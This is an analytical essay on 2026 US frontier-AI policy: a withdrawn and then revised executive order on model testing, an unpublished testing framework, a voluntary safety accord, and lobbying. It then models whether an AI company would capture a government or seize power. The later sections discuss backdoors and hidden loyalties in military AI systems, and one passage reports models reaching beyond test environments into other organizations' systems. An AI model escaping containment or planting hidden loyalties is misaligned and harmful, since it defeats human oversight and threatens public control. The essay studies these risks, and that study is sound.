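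In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Newsday (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street's chief executives about it.

### The order Trump didn't sign

Officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating an executive order in response. Under their draft, developers could volunteer their most advanced models for testing by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials briefed leading AI companies on the draft and that at least two, Anthropic and OpenAI, supported it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, citing The New York Times, reports that officials also briefed Google.

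Trump invited technology executives to watch him sign the order on May 21. Some were already on their way to Washington when he called off the signing. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI and crypto czar until late March, seems to have done the most to stop the order. He had attended briefings on it that week and reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, he began raising concerns the night before the planned signing, then surprised White House staff by calling Trump on Thursday morning. He reportedly argued that voluntary vetting would work like a licensing system and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory.

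The roles of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, are less clear. Both run companies that develop advanced models, and The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from them and Sacks had convinced Trump not to sign. Musk denied this, writing that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign" and that he still didn't know what was in the order, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). Meta said that Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump only afterward. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which doesn't settle whether they did so before or after his decision.

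Trump may not have needed much persuading. One source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that he "just hates regulation." Semafor reports that the callers also had allies inside the White House, at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. Some of the objections were practical. People in the industry wondered why the Treasury would take the lead on software flaws, which other agencies usually handle, and whether a 90-day review would keep companies from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to test it themselves.

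### Twelve days later

Trump signed a new version of the order on June 2, without a ceremony. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to these partners, although news reports generally described them as coming before its public release.

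The order also says that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing. The Washington Times (2026) treats that clause as an important difference from the scrapped draft. The two clearest changes therefore match the objections Sacks had reportedly made. The review would cause less delay, and the text now ruled out treating it as a license. The clause gives companies limited protection, because a later president could sign a different order.

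Politico called the shorter window the AI industry's "latest victory," as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but emphasizes that it builds substantial government machinery and marks the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Both descriptions are accurate. The companies that wanted less oversight had gained 60 days compared with the May draft, but they still faced more oversight than they had before Mythos.

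Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it a step in the right direction but disliked how much discretion it gave the NSA director. He feared the government could use that discretion against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

### Rules the public can't read

The agencies had 60 days to work out the details. On August 4, representatives of Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft of the testing framework. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Only companies that might take part would see it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country couldn't have "secret, voluntary rules"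 for such an important technology.

Forlini could not establish whether the secrecy was meant to protect national security, avoid outside comment, or serve some other purpose. A security reason is plausible, because developers who knew exactly how the government measured hacking ability could train a model to score just below the threshold. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had pointed out in June that classification might let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. A company taking part in the process would notice such a change and could complain, whereas a consumer group probably wouldn't know.

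### A "morally binding" accord

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, in some cases into other organizations' systems. On September 29, Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House and released the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was his new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives who signed: Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump also signed it, and the House speaker and the commerce secretary attended the lunch.

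The accord is a page long, plus signatures. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including on cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently;
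- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that problems are fixed.

These checks could be useful because a board committee that learned of a serious failure would find it harder to ignore. But TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the accord mentions no penalties, that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators, and that they don't have to publish the findings.

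Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that he compared it to a constitution and said he was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start," while Sacks, who hadn't signed it but was again advising Trump, treated the work as finished. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

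| Text | Who would examine the models | When | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft order, May 21 | National security agencies | Up to 90 days before release | Voluntary; never signed |
| Executive order, June 2 | Federal agencies, with the NSA deciding which models qualify | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Voluntary for companies; rules out licensing |
| Testing framework, August | Unpublished | Unpublished | Voluntary |
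| Accord, September 29 | The company, an outside auditor and a board committee | During training and deployment | None |

The accord left the June order in place, so the government's voluntary reviews could continue. But it put the companies in charge of the broadest checks, which cover more than cyber capabilities.

### Counting the wins

These disputes are examples of the first face of power, which Robert Dahl studied in New Haven by counting who won each decision. In May, Sacks vetoed a plan that Anthropic and OpenAI supported, and in June the two companies got a weaker version of it. Musk and Zuckerberg were on the winning side in May, whether or not they had helped bring about the veto.

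Dahl's method can show who succeeded but not why. Nobody has published a record of the phone calls, and much of what is known about them comes from people who spoke anonymously and may have wanted to look influential or to blame someone else. There is also no evidence like that for the 2013 House bill, whose text reporters could match line by line to Citigroup's wording. A company's suggested edits to the May draft would be much better evidence than more accounts of who called whom.

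Trump's May 21 decision looks like the result of successful lobbying of an already sympathetic president rather than capture, because he could clearly have decided otherwise. He had an order ready to sign, with the support of several departments and two leading AI companies, and he signed a similar one less than two weeks later. His administration also used export controls in June to force Anthropic to take two of its models off the market.

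### Licensing stays off the agenda

A requirement that companies get permission before releasing a model never came up for a decision. Shortly before the planned signing, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers." The June order explicitly ruled out licensing.

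Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who described the second face of power, would have looked for a grievance that officials had declined to take up. They could have found one in the week of the planned signing, when more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed an open letter urging Trump to test and approve powerful models before their release. This case is stronger than Gary's in one respect, because the letter shows that people wanted the policy.

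The licensing case is weaker evidence of company influence in another respect. U.S. Steel was by far the most likely reason for Gary's silence, but some people in Washington opposed licensing for their own reasons. No report shows that anyone from the industry asked Wiles to respond to Hassett. Licensing could have failed because officials feared how AI companies would react, because Trump dislikes regulation, or because few people in the administration supported it to begin with.

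Congress also kept AI on its agenda. Members had introduced at least 99 AI bills by October, and the American Action Forum, a policy group, classed about half of them as attempts to reduce harms. Most bills never become law, but these put the arguments on the record. The unpublished testing framework is a better example of the second face of power, because outsiders can hardly object to a threshold they have never seen.

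### The race with China

Trump cited China when he explained why he hadn't signed the May order. Sacks had also argued that regulation would slow American companies in a race with China that they might lose. If officials accept this argument, they will reject many proposed regulations without being asked, so a company doesn't need to fight each one.

Experts on AI policy had described this method two years earlier. In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asking which methods companies were using to influence American policy. They spoke with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and foundations, but no one then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, more than any other method. One form of it was telling policymakers that the United States must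 avoid regulation to win an "AI arms race" with China. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings, came up in 13 interviews, influence through academia in 10, and control of information in nine.

These numbers show how many interviewees thought a method important, not how well it worked. The study also took place before there were federal rules on general-purpose AI to enforce. But *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a more recent study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, also found "national interest" among the arguments the industry used most.

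An argument can be true, and can originate elsewhere, even if companies use it. China has strong AI developers, and American officials have their own reasons to worry about a rival's technology. Sacks appears to believe sincerely that regulation is dangerous, much as Alan Greenspan believed in unregulated financial markets. Showing that the industry used the third face of power, in which the powerful shape what others want, would require evidence that Trump or his advisers held a different view before the industry reached them. Trump's record suggests that he already opposed regulation in general.

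The public has been harder to convince. The day after Trump postponed the order, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, released a poll of Republican voters. It found that 79 percent wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87 percent wanted it to be able to block models that threaten national security. A group that wants stricter rules paid for the poll, so its questions may have encouraged these answers. Kahn describes similar worries in many other polls, but they are mostly about jobs, education and children's mental health. Someone who fears losing a job to AI doesn't necessarily care about testing for cyberattacks. Still, the results should have looked quite different if the industry had shaped what Americans in general wanted. Any success the China argument had was mainly among officials, which makes it more like the cultural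 capture that James Kwak described on Wall Street.

Wei and colleagues found only partial support for that comparison in 2024. The status of technology executives and engineers came up as a source of influence in seven interviews, and one interviewee said politicians wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO." But nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way financial regulators had with banks. In September 2026, Trump took reporters' questions on the White House driveway for about half an hour with the executives lined up behind him.

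### What the money bought

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). This was 22 percent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

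These are small amounts for such companies. OpenAI alone was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion that September. Musk spent nearly $300 million on the 2024 election, about eight times what the three companies had spent on lobbying in almost three years. Trump signed the testing order in June, so the third-quarter spending came too late to explain the changes to it. The most effective lobbying of the year was probably a phone call, which costs almost nothing.

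A combined total for the three companies also hides what each was asking for. Project On Government Oversight points out that some AI companies favor more oversight, so their lobbyists may sometimes be working against each other. This contradicts the complaint by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit called the Alliance for Secure AI Action, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation."

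The same split appears in election spending, where the sums are larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor safeguards.

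Campaign money can have an effect before anyone spends it. Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would support like-minded candidates, and one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If a member of Congress drops a bill for fear of hostile advertising, there is no donation to trace. Counting the winners a group backed in the November 2026 midterms would miss this effect. It could also exaggerate the group's influence, because donors like to support candidates who are going to win anyway.

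### Each side calls the other a captor

The strongest objection to calling federal policy captured is that the AI industry didn't agree on what it wanted. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the "biggest channel of influence" was a perceived consensus among companies, because governments tend to defer to it. In May 2026 the companies disagreed. The view that won belonged to a few people who could reach Trump at the right moment, and Anthropic and OpenAI were on the other side. This is better evidence that some individuals had privileged access than that the industry, or a single dominant company, controlled policy.

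Both camps have used the word "capture" against their opponents. While Sacks was AI czar, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering," and an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner repeated the accusation with approval. The accusation follows George Stigler's theory, since it implies that Anthropic wants rules that would keep out smaller competitors who can't afford to comply.

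Amodei answered the charge in August. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he says that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of," and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain size. Such exemptions would protect a small start-up, though perhaps not one growing large enough to threaten Anthropic.

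Wei and colleagues give some reasons to doubt Sacks's version. Most of their interviewees worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The researchers also suspected that some companies' accusations of capture were self-serving. Most interviewees didn't think American AI policy had been captured by early 2024, although many worried about how much influence companies already had.

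### Did the industry write its own rules?

Eight days before the accord, the conservative columnist Timothy Carney argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) that big business has no need to capture AI regulations because it has "custody, as the father of the regulations." He rejects the picture that the word "capture" suggests, in which the government first had its own policy and an industry then diverted it.

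Some of the experts interviewed in 2024 had seen a similar pattern in policies that companies wrote for themselves, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and in voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023. One said that these announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer thought that large companies might want the law to require what they already did, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* predicts that Anthropic will benefit because companies that dislike unpredictable government orders may now ask for a formal approval process, which it says Anthropic wanted all along.

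Carney's description doesn't fit the testing order well. Government officials negotiated its text for weeks and disagreed about which agency should be in charge. A company that had originated the order also would not have needed anyone to call the president on the morning of the signing. The description fits the September accord better, since the companies promised to check themselves and to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. But it is unclear from the published accounts who drafted the accord, and the companies may have accepted terms that the White House proposed. If Congress later writes the four layers into law, it will probably rely on standards the companies have developed in those meetings.

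## Why a company would keep the government in place

None of the companies that bargained with the White House in 2026 tried to replace it, and none had the power to. A company with a much larger lead could openly replace the government, or it could leave officials in their posts and control their decisions. The main reasons to leave them there are that ruling through an existing government should take less force and that a failed attempt should do the company less harm.

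### Obedience is cheaper than force

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, distinguished authority from the power that comes with a monopoly. A big bank may be able to push other banks into a cartel because they can't afford to refuse its terms. It has authority over them only if it can expect them to obey whatever it orders. A dominant AI company would start out like the bank. It could dictate terms to anyone who needed its systems, but it could not draft a soldier, summon a witness or send anyone to prison.

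Weber thought that habit, self-interest and personal loyalty were too unreliable to support a system of rule, even together. Normally people also have to believe that the ruler has a right to command. They may base that belief on law, tradition or devotion to an exceptional leader. Modern governments rely mainly on law, so people obey the office, and a new president doesn't have to win them over before they pay their taxes. A company ruling in its own name would hold no such office. Its founder might inspire devotion, but Weber observed that such leaders tend to lose their authority when they stop succeeding.

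*Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, by the political scientist Margaret Levi (2019), describes three situations in which people might obey a government. Those who consider it untrustworthy and illegitimate comply only under coercion. Those who trust it to keep its promises and treat people fairly will comply if they also believe it will make everyone else comply. Those who also consider it legitimate will comply without coercion or the belief that others will be made to.

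A company that openly replaced a government could perhaps get some people to pay taxes willingly by providing excellent services, but it would still have to catch those who didn't pay. If 95 of every 100 taxpayers pay unprompted, collectors have to pursue five, compared with fifty if only half pay unprompted. *Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi and Sacks, 2007) makes the general point that legitimacy lowers the cost of governing because rulers need less coercion and monitoring.

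Keeping the government doesn't guarantee obedience. In both world wars, English-speaking Canadians volunteered for military service in high numbers while French-speaking Canadians resisted, although they had the same government. Levi attributes this partly to broken promises about bilingual education. She also argues that people care how their rulers came to power. Donald Trump became president despite losing the popular vote in 2016, which the constitution allows, but possible Russian meddling raised a more serious doubt about his legitimacy. Proof that a company was secretly directing a president would presumably raise even more doubt. The company would get the full benefit of the government's legitimacy only while people didn't know about its role or didn't mind it.

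A surviving government also comes with courts, tax collectors, an army and treaties. Other countries might not deal with a company that had replaced it. American law bars direct aid to a government after a military coup or decree has overthrown its leaders. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) notes that the administration can seek a national security waiver, and advises American officials to negotiate with coup leaders once they have consolidated power. A company that seized a country might therefore eventually win the recognition that a captured government would have kept all along.

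Officials would also take the blame for unpopular decisions. Voters who disliked a tax could vote out the president who signed it, and the company could then try to capture the next president. Research on foreign aid offers some evidence on whether people's opinion of a government depends on who provides its services. As Levi recounts, a survey in Zambia found that foreign aid improved citizens' relationship with the state, while field experiments in Uganda suggested the opposite. In Bangladesh, telling people about foreign aid improved their opinion of local government but hardly changed their opinion of the national one. So a company that supplied a government's services might sometimes increase support for that government, but it couldn't count on this.

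### No day on which to resist

A coup happens on a particular day, so opponents learn of it at the same time and know that others have too, which makes it easier to act together. Capture might consist of a contract in March, an appointment in June and a clause in a spending bill in December. A general strike against any one of these would look absurd. After annexations gave many people in India a common grievance and a revolt followed, the British went back to ruling through princes.

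Armies have made a similar choice in countries where they could easily have governed openly. Cook's *Ruling But Not Governing* describes how officers in Egypt, Algeria and, for a long time, Turkey stayed in the background and maintained a democratic facade, with elections, several parties and a relatively free press. Because they controlled the weapons, they could also take power openly if the facade stopped working for them. In Egypt, General El-Sisi overthrew President Morsi in July 2013 (Katz 2026, *Durable, Fickle, or Irrelevant?*). A company without an army could not fall back on force in this way.

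### The record of coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) found 457 open attempts to seize power, of which 227, or 49.7 percent, succeeded. A coup counted as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days. The 1991 Soviet coup counted as a failure because its leaders removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

These odds probably overstate a plotter's chance of success. Powell and Thyne left out plots that never became visible attempts, because governments often invent or exaggerate them. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, counts conspiracies separately. Between 1945 and early 2026 it recorded 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Plotters succeeded in about 54 percent of attempts, but in only 41 percent of cases when conspiracies are included. Even the lower figure leaves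 out people who gave up the idea early because they saw that they had no chance.

A company would also be an unusual coup plotter. Powell and Thyne count only coups by the military or other elites inside the state, so a company acting alone would fall outside their data. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) covers 474 coups, of which civilians led only a small number. Even a civilian high in government can fail for lack of troops, as Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, did in 1962. The historian Crane Brinton, whom Katz quotes, concluded that no government had ever fallen to attackers before losing control of its armed forces or the ability to use them effectively.

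The figures also provide little evidence about rich democracies. Timoneda et al. note that nearly three-quarters of coup attempts happen in dictatorships. Only 12 of the attempts Powell and Thyne recorded took place in Europe, and four of those succeeded.

A failed coup can bring severe punishment. The Denver Gazette mentions the conviction of Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro and the life sentences given in April 2025 to the American accomplices of Christian Malanga, who led a failed coup in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, had more than a dozen people executed in 1978 over an alleged plot. But by one recent estimate, 40 percent of coup conspirators get relatively light punishment.

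Companies caught influencing officials have usually risked much less. The Colton letters, for example, did the Southern Pacific's owners little lasting harm in California.

### Putting numbers on the choice

A simple calculation brings these considerations together. Let G be the value of full control over a country, p the chance that an open seizure succeeds, and L the loss if it fails. The expected value of trying is then

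pG − (1 − p)L.

Capture yields only a share, s, of full control. If q is its chance of success and l the smaller loss from failure, it is worth

qsG − (1 − q)l.

Suppose seizing power is worth 100 to the company if it succeeds and loses it 100 if it fails. Capturing the government has an 80% chance of success, gives the company 60% of the value of a successful seizure, and loses it 10 if it fails. The expected value of capture is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 = 46. If a seizure succeeds with probability p, its expected value is 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100, which exceeds 46 only if p is above 0.73. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for an AI company.

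About half of past coups succeeded. At that rate, seizing power in this example is worth nothing on average, so capturing the government would be better even if it gave the company only 3 percent of full control. This result depends heavily on how large the losses are and on whether the company can keep its role hidden.

| Change to the example | Value of capture | Seizure is better if p exceeds |
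|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.73 |
| Capture yields more control (s = 0.9) | 70 | 0.85 |
| Capture is harder to achieve (q = 0.6) | 32 | 0.66 |
| Failed capture costs as much as a failed coup (l = 100) | 28 | 0.64 |
| Failed plotters have a 40 percent chance of losing only 10 (L = 64) | 46 | 0.67 |
| A failed coup costs twice as much (L = 200) | 46 | 0.82 |

The fourth row could become important over time. A company might face only a scandal if reporters found out about its early campaign donations, but its executives might face a treason trial if they had since planted hidden loyalties in the army's AI systems. Retreating to ordinary business might not protect them by then.

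The formula also treats capture and seizure as alternatives, although a company could try one and then the other. Years of placing friendly officials might improve the odds of a later coup. "Success" should also cover the same period for both. Seven days in power is a low standard for a coup, while a company ruling through a government might have to keep its control secret for decades.

### How AI could change the odds

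AI could make open seizure easier by removing the need to win over soldiers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the effects of very rapid AI progress, considers backdoors and insider instructions that could turn an automated military against its government. It also suggests that a company at the technological frontier might quickly build a new automated military. Brinton's condition would then matter less, because the attackers could have their own army. If this raised p to 0.9, seizure in the example would be worth 80. Capture would be worth only 78 even if it yielded full control, because it would still have a 20 percent chance of failing.

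AI could also give a company more control over a government it has captured. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that when AI systems shape what citizens see and believe before public institutions notice, the state's authority comes to depend on AI's power over information. Officials might then respond sincerely to a public mood that a company's systems had helped create. The company would benefit only if it could steer what its systems showed people and rivals' systems were not showing them something else.

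Some abilities would help a company either seize power openly or control the existing government. A backdoor into the army's drones would make a coup more likely to succeed, but a company that let a president know about it might get what it wanted without a coup. The subsidiary forces in India's princely states put much the same pressure on the princes. So greater military power doesn't by itself make a company more likely to seize power openly.

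### Officials with a secret to sell

Capture also has drawbacks for the company. Officials who know who is giving the orders can refuse, delay or ask for more money, and they can bargain by threatening to go public. Weber thought the tie between a ruler and his staff was unstable if it rested only on material interests. If ten officials know the secret and each independently has a 2 percent chance of revealing it in any year, the chance that all of them stay silent for ten years is about 13 percent. Fewer people would have to know if the company used AI advisers with secret loyalties.

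Secrecy also limits what a company can ask for. An official can defend a tax break or a favorable export rule as his own idea, but he couldn't easily explain giving a software company command of the navy. In the formula, s might therefore be close to 1 for a company that wanted low taxes and weak regulation, and much lower for one that wanted to remake society.

A captured president can also lose an election, die or fall to somebody else's coup, and the company then has to capture a successor. The Southern Pacific dealt with this by controlling nominations, until the direct primary made that harder. But a company that ruled openly could lose power too. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that coups tend to lead to more coups, so a company that had taken a country by force would have reason to fear another one.

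### What if there is little left to capture?

A company may not want a government at all. The economist Samuel Hammond forecast in *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that AI would cause slow governments to fragment or "recede to a few core competencies" while private providers took over many public services. He compared the result to an airport, which searches visitors, scans their faces and contracts out most of its work. People accept this partly because they can choose not to fly.

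Hammond uses ride-sharing as a small-scale example. Cities used to regulate taxis through licenses and commissions. Uber and Lyft replaced much of this with ratings, tracking and prices set by software. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years. The companies didn't need to capture the taxi commission once most riders had left the system it regulated.

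He expects something similar to happen to much of the federal government. In his forecast, courts overwhelmed by AI-written lawsuits lose business to private arbitrators, regulators can't keep up with new products, and families leave public schools for AI tutors. By the late 2030s, the federal government has become "a glorified nexus of competitive contracts," and afterward many cities reorganize as company towns. The government keeps its formal authority but has much less to decide. In the formula, G shrinks, and so does the reward for either capturing the government or seizing power from it.

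The word "competitive" is important in Hammond's phrase, which imagines many providers and customers who can leave. If every school, arbitrator and private city instead bought its AI from the same company, that company could have great influence over all of them without controlling Washington.

Companies might also need the government more than this forecast suggests. Uber still needed public roads, enforceable contracts and, in California, a favorable law on its drivers' status. A private arbitrator's ruling is worth little if the loser refuses to pay and nobody can seize his property. In Hammond's forecast, America still has an army in the 2040s, and it is busy with threats inside the country. A dominant company could be willing to let the weather service and the schools close and still want to control the army.

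### When the company would drop the front

Weber also wrote that a ruler may be secure enough to "drop even the pretence" of legitimacy if his staff clearly share his interests against everyone else's, as a bodyguard might, and his subjects are helpless. AI could conceivably create both conditions. Automated police and soldiers that reliably obeyed the company would be more dependable than any human bodyguard, and people whose labor nobody needed could not threaten to strike.

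Even then, the company would have to gain something by ruling openly. Suppose it already has the 60 points of control from the example and is sure of keeping them. A seizure worth 200p − 100 is better only if p exceeds 0.8, or 0.975 if capture yields 95 points. This is roughly why Kastner's executive declines a coup that he would probably win.

The company would be most likely to abandon its front government when it felt either completely secure or threatened. If the government were about to nationalize its laboratories, or a president-elect had promised to prosecute its executives, waiting to take over openly would be much less attractive. The company might also want something that officials could never plausibly order, or tire of paying and persuading them.

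### Capture without a plan

A company can also gain influence over a government without anyone planning it. A department may buy software to save money, and the salesperson may want only a commission. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) describes how Palantir, which sells data analysis software, and similar companies have entered health, tax and defense departments by promising efficiency. It argues that as this continues, the state becomes less able to govern the technology and increasingly deals with it as a customer.

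Citizens could lose influence in the same gradual way. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, summarizes the "gradual disempowerment" argument that Kulveit and colleagues made in 2025. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes. If AI did most of the work and the companies that ran it paid most of the taxes, officials would have less reason to listen to anyone else.

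*Position* compares this to oil states, whose rulers get most of their income from oil instead of their citizens' labor. It claims that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have used oil money to pay for public jobs and services. Rulers who don't need their people's taxes may still want to keep them content. But citizens who depend on government spending have less to bargain with, and the government has a strong reason to protect the industry that funds it.

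A company could reach this position without anyone there having thought about p or q, so an investigator would find no plot. Its executives might first have to choose between giving up power and defending it when a government tried to change suppliers or raise their taxes and found that it couldn't.

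## Whether the surviving government still checks the company

A government that a company has captured still has the legal power to arrest the company's executives, tax its profits and cancel its contracts. Some people think officials could use these powers whenever they wanted to, even after years of not using them, while others think a government that stops making decisions gradually loses the ability to make them.

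### Two views of unused power

Dormant authority is authority that an office still has in law but no longer uses. It can last because everybody knows who holds it. Suppose a president orders the police to arrest the head of an AI company, and the executive tells them not to. Every officer knows that the president's order is the lawful one and that the other officers know this too, so an officer who obeyed the executive would expect to be on the losing side. The president doesn't have to convince anyone that she is in charge, but the executive would have to convince nearly everyone within hours that he is.

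The same goes for the bank clerk who receives a court order to freeze the company's accounts, and for the utility ordered to cut off its electricity. Voters can also start using power they have barely used, as Californians did in 1910. The company has to keep control of every office that could act against it, because its opponents need only one official with the right title and the courage to act.

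The opposing view is that an official title is useless without people who can carry out orders. If 15 percent of a department's experienced engineers leave each year and nobody replaces them, fewer than 20 percent remain after ten years. Those left may not know how to pay pensions or run air defenses without the company. A president also has to learn that something is wrong before she can order an arrest, and her briefings may come through the company's systems.

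Even a well-informed president may be unable to make a believable threat. If cutting off the company would also shut down hospitals and ground the air force, the company will assume she won't do it. Large banks had similar leverage in 2008. She may also be unable to rely on the police if the company's software dispatches them, or if many of them are machines that the company trained.

Both views could be right, because people can keep a title long after they have lost the means to use it. Past reversals therefore have to be judged partly by what the winners had besides a title.

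### The emperor's name and other people's armies

Kastner's executive becomes a kind of shogun, and Japan's shoguns lost power to an emperor who had been a figurehead. From 1603 the Tokugawa family ruled Japan under a military title that the emperor formally granted. The emperor lived in Kyoto with no army and little money. In 1858 the shogunate asked him to approve a trade treaty with the United States, hoping to quiet its critics. He refused, but the shogunate signed anyway, which allowed its enemies to oppose it in the emperor's name.

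The last shogun, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, gave his governing authority back to the emperor in November 1867. He seems to have expected to remain the most powerful man in the country, since his family still had far more land than anyone else. But on January 3, 1868, troops led by Satsuma, one of the semi-independent domains that made up much of Japan, took over the palace gates, and their allies at court announced that the emperor, who was 15, had resumed direct rule. Later that month Yoshinobu's much larger army marched on Kyoto and lost. The troops of Satsuma and its ally Choshu fought well and carried an imperial banner, which marked the shogun's soldiers as rebels, and some of his allies changed sides.

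The Japanese emperor's title was still powerful after more than 250 years in which he had hardly governed, which is strong evidence that formal authority can last. But it was the domains of Satsuma and Choshu, not the emperor, that used this authority against the shogunate. They had their own soldiers, taxes and officials because the shogunate had never absorbed them. The shogunate lacked both a monopoly on force and a claim to rule that didn't depend on the emperor. After it fell, men from the victorious domains ran the country in his name. An AI company that kept a powerless president might likewise have less to fear from her than from a general or a rival company that gained the ability to act in her name.

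### An arrest in Siberia and a canceled share sale

Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, was the richest man in Russia in 2003. He had acquired Yukos cheaply during the privatizations of the 1990s, when a few businessmen had great influence over Boris Yeltsin's government. Under Yeltsin's successor, Vladimir Putin, Khodorkovsky funded opposition parties and had allies in parliament. In October 2003 armed agents boarded his plane in Novosibirsk and arrested him. Prosecutors charged him with fraud and tax evasion, and tax officials sent Yukos enormous bills. The state then auctioned the company's main oil fields, and Rosneft, a state oil company, soon acquired them. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in custody.

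Putin's government used the police, the tax office and the courts against Khodorkovsky, which had all existed throughout the years when businessmen seemed to run the country. He had no armed force that could resist them, and he lacked public sympathy because many Russians thought the fortunes of the 1990s were stolen. His main asset was also easy to take over, since oil wells can't move and other engineers can run them.

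China's regulators needed even less force against Ant Group, whose payment app, Alipay, had about a billion users. In late October 2020 Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators in a speech. On November 2 officials summoned him and two of Ant's executives. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. Ant needed official approval to sell its shares, and no court or legislature would overrule the regulators. Its users didn't come to its aid, because the app kept working and they lost nothing.

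Neither businessman controlled his government the way a shogun did. Their cases are good evidence that a state can discipline a very rich company, but weaker evidence that a captured state can free itself. The cases are also famous because the governments won. If officials somewhere decided not to arrest an executive because he was indispensable, historians may never hear of it.

### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

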